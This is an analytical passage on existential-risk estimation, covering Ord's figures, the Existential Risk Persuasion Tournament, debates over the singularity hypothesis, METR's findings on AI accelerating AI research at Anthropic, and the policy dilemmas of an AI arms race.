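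The argument for the accelerator's safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the visible stars or planets. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weak evidence, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. After correcting for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

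The second term of the formula depends just as much on the risk if the argument is flawed. The table repeats the illustration with other values but keeps the report's own figure at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk is then 1 in 1,000 | Total if the risk is then 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
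| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

The right-hand column is far less alarming, and Ord and colleagues concede that this input, roughly the probability a sensible person would assign without the argument, is the hardest to estimate. They use it to answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, there was at least a mechanism that serious physicists thought worth checking.

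Independent arguments for safety help because a disaster would require all of them to fail. Physicists gave three layers of argument that black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider would be safe: tiny black holes would evaporate; any that lasted would probably keep an electric charge and so behave like those that cosmic rays would already have made; and stars would not have survived if lasting, uncharged ones were dangerous. These layers are much more reassuring than a very small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10^−40, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

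The correction has little effect on an estimate that is already high. A one-in-a-million chance of error does not matter to an estimate of 10 per cent, and serious doubt about the reasoning could lower that estimate as easily as raise it.

### Ord's estimates and the tournament

Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years comes mostly from the risks he assigns to AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in 30). He put nuclear war at only one in 1,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that he meant these figures to show the right order of magnitude, and that David Thorstad thinks the figure for engineered pandemics is too high. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophic risk gave a similar overall figure, a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Both estimates relied on the judgement of people working in the same small field, so their agreement is not independent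 confirmation.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to improve on such judgements. Its 169 participants included experts on particular hazards, experts on existential risk in general, and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about world events, usually no more than two years ahead. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

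The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the others would say and earned more if those predictions were accurate. This rewards people for understanding the other side, but it could also reward a close-knit group for knowing its own members' opinions. Superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting one another.

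The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The table shows the tournament's median forecasts for 2100 beside Ord's estimates. The forecasts are taken from Hadshar, the institute and the discussion of the results.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts on that hazard | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
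|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 6% (all experts) | 17% |

Ord's figures cover a longer period and include permanent collapse, so part of the difference is a matter of definition. Definitions do not explain the gap between the two groups in the tournament. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports one small exception, in which superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1 per cent and experts put it at 0.85 per cent.

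Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed because forecasts about the distant future carried little risk of embarrassment. In support, they found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Some participants instead blamed the format, describing slow exchanges of written comments among mostly anonymous teammates. About half the experts dropped out.

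The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction may be more willing to spend months forecasting it.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's researchers thought tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament did not test this.

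### What later scoring showed

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent.

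This supports the experts on how fast AI would improve, but not necessarily on how dangerous it would be. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts may have been right about AI because they expected faster progress in general.

Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts were considerably more accurate, but not clearly better than extending the trend. A person's accuracy on the short-run questions was not significantly related to their estimates of long-run risk, so the scores give no reason to prefer either side's probability of extinction.

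Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had given AI a 0.2 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 raised this to 1 per cent when they assumed that machines able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Faster progress should therefore raise both groups' estimates without closing the gap between them.

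A later and much larger survey asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Worry thus extends beyond specialists in existential risk. But expertise in building AI systems does not imply expertise in how societies fail, and these respondents had less time to think and no reward for accuracy.

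### Deciding when estimates differ tenfold

The estimates can be averaged, but the result depends on the method. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters gave 0.01 per cent and Ord 3.3 per cent. The ordinary average of these is 1.7 per cent, while the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease, is 0.18 per cent. Reporting a range would be more honest than reporting either figure.

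It is often more useful to ask how high the risk would have to be for a decision to change. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and that a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Leaving future generations out, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is higher than

cost ÷ (0.1 × $8,000 trillion).

| Cost of the programme | Lowest risk that justifies it | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Experts (3%) | Ord (10%) |
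|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.006% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 0.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $50 trillion | 6% | No | No | Yes |

People whose risk estimates differ 26-fold can therefore agree on the first programme, and need to settle their disagreement only for the expensive ones. They might still disagree about whether the first programme would work. The calculation also relies on expected value, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to, although the probabilities here are not tiny and the calculation counts only people now alive.

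The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on any of the risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war in their final answers. This suggests that they saw AI as neglected rather than as the greatest danger.

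*Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) argues that good estimates require large investments and should be designed to support decisions. By that reasoning, a government would gain little from refining its estimate when considering the $50 billion programme, but would have good reason to pay for more research when considering the $5 trillion one.

Scenarios can help when even a range of probabilities seems arbitrary. Officials can describe several ways a disaster might unfold, see which measures would help in each, and look for early signs of the worst. They could then prefer measures that are worthwhile under every estimate. Food reserves and clean indoor air, for example, also reduce ordinary harm, although neither would stop a machine that was trying to kill people.

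Precaution goes further by requiring the people who create a danger to show that it is acceptably small. This requirement is easiest to justify when society would lose little by forgoing the technology, as with mirror bacteria. It gives less guidance when delaying the technology is also dangerous.

### The case against numbers

Stating a guess as a number can make it seem more reliable than it is. Beard and colleagues found that researchers still repeat weak estimates when better ones exist, and that they often leave out their uncertainty for fear of seeming less credible. When estimating the risk of nuclear war, one researcher chose evidence to avoid looking alarmist. Readers who see only the final figure cannot tell that it reflects such choices. In such a small field, researchers can also repeat a few guesses until they look like a consensus.

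Carl Sagan thought apocalyptic predictions needed higher standards of evidence than other claims because so much was at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that the same high stakes make a possible disaster worth attention even at a fairly low probability. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers, who had no large statistical trials to support them. Both positions can be right if they apply to different decisions, since it should take less evidence to justify an investigation than to justify emergency powers.

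Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that people who reject them still have to judge the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to working with imprecise and contested probabilities. A government that turns down the $50 billion programme in the example is acting as though the risk were below 0.006 per cent or the programme would not work, even if no official says so. If officials write that assumption down, other people can object to it.

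This reply is convincing about the need to compare risks, but it does not show that anyone needs a precise probability. The decision in the example reveals only whether the government thinks the risk is above or below some threshold. Assessors can also report their confidence in an estimate separately from the estimate itself, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does with separate terms for likelihood and confidence. Under that system, the risk of extinction from an asteroid would be very low with high confidence, while an assessor could give a much higher figure for AI with low confidence.

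## Whether the singularity framing helps or distorts an assessment

Many of the highest estimates of existential risk assume that AI will soon make all kinds of research much faster. If so, forecasts for most other technologies are already out of date. If not, planning around a singularity could waste money and attention, or lead governments to rush into a danger they could have approached slowly. Researchers can partly test the assumption because it concerns rates of growth, and they have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

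### Thorstad's five doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he gives five reasons for doubting that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He first points out how extraordinary such growth would be. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it increases that much in less than 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Past acceleration is poor evidence that growth will follow such a curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, whose growth had been accelerating for centuries. Their curve reached infinity in 2026, but the actual growth rate began to fall within about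 a decade of their work.

Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies did enough extra research to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity.

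The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a chip overheats if too much energy passes through it.

Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing produced roughly linear improvement. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This seems the weakest of his five reasons, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Each extra 400 points on a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against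 a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

Thorstad also thinks the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion have little support. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by observing that Alan Turing, who was not vastly more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained. Bostrom assumes that improving a machine gets easier as the machine becomes more intelligent. He cites as evidence that computers had been doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort, but the research on chips contradicts this.

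None of this shows that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad does not claim that it does. He places the burden of proof on those who predict one.

### Growth despite diminishing returns

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace most human labour could make economic growth about ten times faster, even though ideas get harder to find. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but companies could add AI workers as fast as they could pay for computers. They could use the gains from better technology to add more AI workers, who would find more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They still conclude that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

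Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. For example, suppose that AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient, and that each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI systems. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one needs more work than the last. The numbers are illustrative.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
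|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

Progress accelerates in the top row because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites writing, printing and digital networks as inventions that let people share knowledge and so repeat less of each other's work, which can speed up progress even as each further improvement takes more effort.

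The top row cannot continue forever, but it may not have to. A bottleneck that limited research to ten times its present speed would prevent a singularity in Good's sense, but that speed would still be enough for MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade. Thorstad's arguments are much stronger against Bostrom's 18 months than against a decade of fast progress followed by a slowdown.

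### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason to expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention may be fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people can learn new skills, reorganise their work and change the rules. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

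"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. The tool's developer reported good results, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make societies resilient than restrict access to AI. Restriction works only if every capable developer complies, and it concentrates AI in a few companies, so one failure can do more damage. AI systems also often lack the context to recognise misuse, since a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same from a business as from a fraudster. They would put more of the defence where the attack arrives, for example in email filters.

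Their argument about adoption is least convincing for AI research itself. A hospital may need years to approve a new system, but an AI company can start using its own system the day it finishes training. Experts disagreed about this kind of use at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET reports that some observers see it as a sign that AI research will soon be fully automated, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

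### A faster pace or a self-sustaining loop

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean that AI helps people build better AI, or that it does so without them. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves the term for full automation. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses it more loosely and thinks the process is in its early-to-middle stages. Because their definitions differ, the two could disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun even if they agreed on all the facts.

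Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask when an acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that AI alone would keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI's abilities) > 1.

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a system with given abilities. Tom Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Since it has taken twice the effort to double efficiency, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least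 double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent a point.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the real figure. Anthropic's staff said in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any benefit. That implies a productivity gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded, though the staff probably overestimated. Cunningham's team therefore thought in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

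Even a self-sustaining loop might end quickly. If a program already uses a chip at half its capacity, for example, its efficiency can at most double. AI could also get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming, but improve slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, presents a more alarmed view. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced AI, and that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. They cite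 Anthropic's report that in August AI did 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, they also accept that diminishing returns, limited hardware or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent an explosion.

OpenAI's own measurements are mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) but much worse at launching them (35 per cent), and OpenAI regards people as still central to the work.

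The strongest evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's test scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess for the overall speed-up was a factor of two, within a range of 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of this to AI.

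Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes both facts and regards the whole idea as speculative.

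Staff estimates of their own productivity deserve the least weight. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by 19 per cent.

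At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. On a simple reading, that researcher values the agents about as much as having two-thirds more colleagues (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7), far less than twelvefold. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and the companies asked different questions, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust both answers.

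A doubled pace also doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was still adding computing power, even if no faster than before. Establishing that would require evidence that progress keeps accelerating when computing power and staff stay level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates help with research from a sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement, and finds that only the first has been demonstrated.

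Some observers see METR's result as more urgent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, which is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Linch adds that the doubling understates AI's effect on research. AI does not directly supply more chips or data, so the research work itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. If so, a very large increase in research work produced only a doubling of progress, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

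The loop could nevertheless be above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold on Anthropic's figures. If the newest internal model scores less than 4.5 points above the one staff used a few months earlier, a real doubling of research effort between the two would be enough. This calculation is illustrative, since the only evidence of a doubling is what staff said. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was accelerating AI research, but public evidence could not settle whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

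### Pathogen engineering under both framings

AI tools that make it easier to engineer pathogens are a useful test case, because people on both sides regard biological misuse as a serious danger.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will mainly ask how much time is left. AISI warns that automated AI research could speed up the arrival of abilities needed for biological misuse, leaving too little time to test for them or develop safeguards. GovAI lists AI-enabled pandemics among the risks that could arrive before society adapts. On this view, trials showing that novices gained little from mid-2025 AI are out of date almost as soon as researchers publish them.

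Someone who regards AI as a normal technology will look first at the laboratory work an attacker must do. Even with better advice, the attacker still has to obtain materials, learn manual skills and repeat failed experiments. The same person would point out that defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA work regardless of which AI system, if any, the customer used.

| | Singularity framing | Normal-technology framing |
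|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | A few years, with little warning | Decades, with time to learn from smaller incidents |
| Main actors | Leading AI companies and the governments that oversee them | Laboratories, DNA suppliers, health services and regulators |
| Present harms | Secondary, unless they weaken the ability to respond later | The main evidence about risk and the first thing to reduce |
| Preferred measures | Restrict the most capable models, slow development if necessary, build defences in advance | Screen DNA orders, improve laboratory safety, monitor disease, clean indoor air |
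| What would count against it | AI does most AI research for several years, but biology advances at its usual pace | Novices with AI begin to complete whole laboratory projects, or decades of biology arrive in a few years |

The two framings can lead to very different deadlines. Suppose a programme to clean the air in public buildings would take eight years, and a dangerous tool would arrive in 20 years at today's pace. The table shows what happens if biological research speeds up after two years. The numbers are illustrative.

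| Speed of biological research after year 2 | Dangerous tool arrives | Latest start for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Year 20 | Year 12 |
| Twice as fast | Year 11 | Year 3 |
| Five times as fast | Year 5.6 | More than two years ago |

The middle row may be the most useful for planning, because slow experiments would probably limit how far AI could speed up biology. In that case, a government could have little time to spare even without anything like a singularity, but it would have no reason to give up on finishing in time.

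### What the framing adds

Thinking about a singularity helps an assessor notice feedback between technologies. An assessor who studies AI, biology and nuclear weapons separately could overlook the possibility that progress in AI will speed up the other two and bring several hazards close together in time, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

The framing also makes people ask how much lead time a defence needs. Assuming that progress will continue at today's pace is also a forecast, and METR's results suggest that it is already wrong, at least for AI.

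The practical value of this depends on measuring the feedback. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor who watched only public models could have missed the change. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

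### What it can distort

If one event will solve or end everything, other causes can seem pointless. Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis helped to move charitable money from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophe. He also cites a panel of AI researchers who complained that people dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked a broad range of other challenges. The shift may have been right, but its value depends heavily on an assumption about how fast AI's abilities will grow, which donors may never have examined. If that assumption is false, anyone who argues that AI poses an existential risk must also explain how it could overpower humanity without a sudden leap in ability, and why people should act now when later generations might know more.

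The framing also encourages people to forecast dates that they can keep postponing. Someone who predicts superintelligence "within a few years" can repeat the prediction every year and blame the delay on regulation or a shortage of chips. Cotra's calculation is easier to test, since it should be clear by late 2027 whether the acceleration compounded. Sceptics' forecasts can be just as hard to test. Someone who says that AI will spread over decades should also say what rate of adoption, or what fall in the cost of misuse, would change their mind.

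### Urgency and the arms race

The most serious possible distortion is that urgency makes the danger worse. The debate over *Situational Awareness* (2024) shows how this could happen. In it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had earlier argued that economic growth leads to safety and later worked at OpenAI, extended trends in computing power and efficiency to argue that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Vast numbers of copies might then make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less.

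Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies had to build it before China did. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely, and he expected the American government to take over the work in a national project by 2027 or 2028. He also worried about losing control of the AI systems. He thought a comfortable lead would make America safer by giving it time to pause for safety research, which a narrow lead would not allow.

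Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons not to run it. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power, its rivals have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. Racing would make the system harder to control, and a government that did keep control might use the system against its own citizens. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar point about sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and expect states to deter one another from trying to dominate. The GovAI paper warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

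Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead also assumes that China does not respond. If America and China each bring their projects forward by a year, the gap between them stays the same, and both have a year less to make their systems safe. His argument is stronger if China would race at full speed whatever America did. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure of that, and treating it as certain could help make it true. Sears thought this same fear of rivals had defeated earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies.

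The race narrative reached policymakers quickly. In November 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop human-level AI. Many officials already saw AI as a contest with China, so one essay alone does not explain the recommendation.

However, people can expect rapid acceleration without favoring a race. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect AI to improve very quickly but disagree about whether rivals can cooperate, and evidence about the speed of AI research cannot resolve that disagreement.

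### Decisions that come out the same

Some measures are worthwhile whether AI progress explodes or continues at a more ordinary pace. Others make sense only to people who give an explosion a substantial probability.

| Decision | Case if an explosion is likely | Case if AI is a normal technology | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | It makes misuse harder while other defences are unfinished | It works whatever tools the customer used | Yes |
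| Clean indoor air and monitor disease | It takes years, so work must begin early | It also prevents ordinary illness | Yes |
| Make AI companies report how far AI automates their research | It could give early warning | It replaces speculation with data | Yes |
| Plan for large cyberattacks and outbreaks | There may be no time to improvise | They can happen without advanced AI | Yes |
| Restrict access to the most capable models | It could buy time for defences | It concentrates power and may not last | Often not |
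| Limit how fast AI capabilities may grow | It could prevent a loss of control | It delays benefits for little gain | No |
| Start a national race to superintelligence | Its supporters and critics disagree about whether it adds to safety | There is no decisive prize to win | No |

The two sides already agree on some points. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that governments need to be able to follow what those companies are doing, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. OpenAI also thinks the law should require AI companies to report signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

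Reporting could also help with some of the decisions in the lower half of the table. A government could prepare a speed limit on AI in advance and apply it only if progress crossed an agreed threshold, such as a doubled pace of improvement that continued when computing power stayed level. People who think an explosion is unlikely could accept such a rule because they would expect it never to take effect. The regulator would need at least as much access to the companies' data as METR had, and the power to act on evidence that the companies would prefer to keep private.
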